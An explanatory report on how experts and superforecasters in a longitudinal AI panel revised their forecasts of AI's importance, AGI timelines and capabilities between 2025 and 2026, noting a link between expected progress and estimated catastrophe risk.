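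The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how opinions change when researchers ask the same people the same question again. In the summer of 2025, panelists used forecaster Nate Silver's scale to estimate how much AI will matter by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares these forecasts with ones from April and May 2026 for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

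The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. In the 2022 tournament, all the convergence on extinction came from the experts, but here the superforecasters moved further, and towards the experts. The superforecasters' most common view changed from AI being the technology of a decade at the start to the technology of a century by 2026.

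Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% went up by more than a level, and 11% went down by more than a level despite a year of rapid progress. Some of these changes are probably noise, because people seldom give exactly the same answer twice.

The two groups have also come close together on dates. If most of the panel comes to agree this century that artificial general intelligence exists, the median expert expects that to happen by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Superforecasters expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. In 2022, a different group of superforecasters had predicted slower AI progress on the Mathematical Olympiad than experts did.

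Panelists can agree about AI's importance and still disagree about its danger, because Silver's scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. A panelist at level 10 could expect either extinction or a golden age. But the two beliefs are connected, since the panel's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. Panelists who have come to expect faster progress should therefore raise their estimates of catastrophe, unless they have also become more confident that people can keep AI under control.
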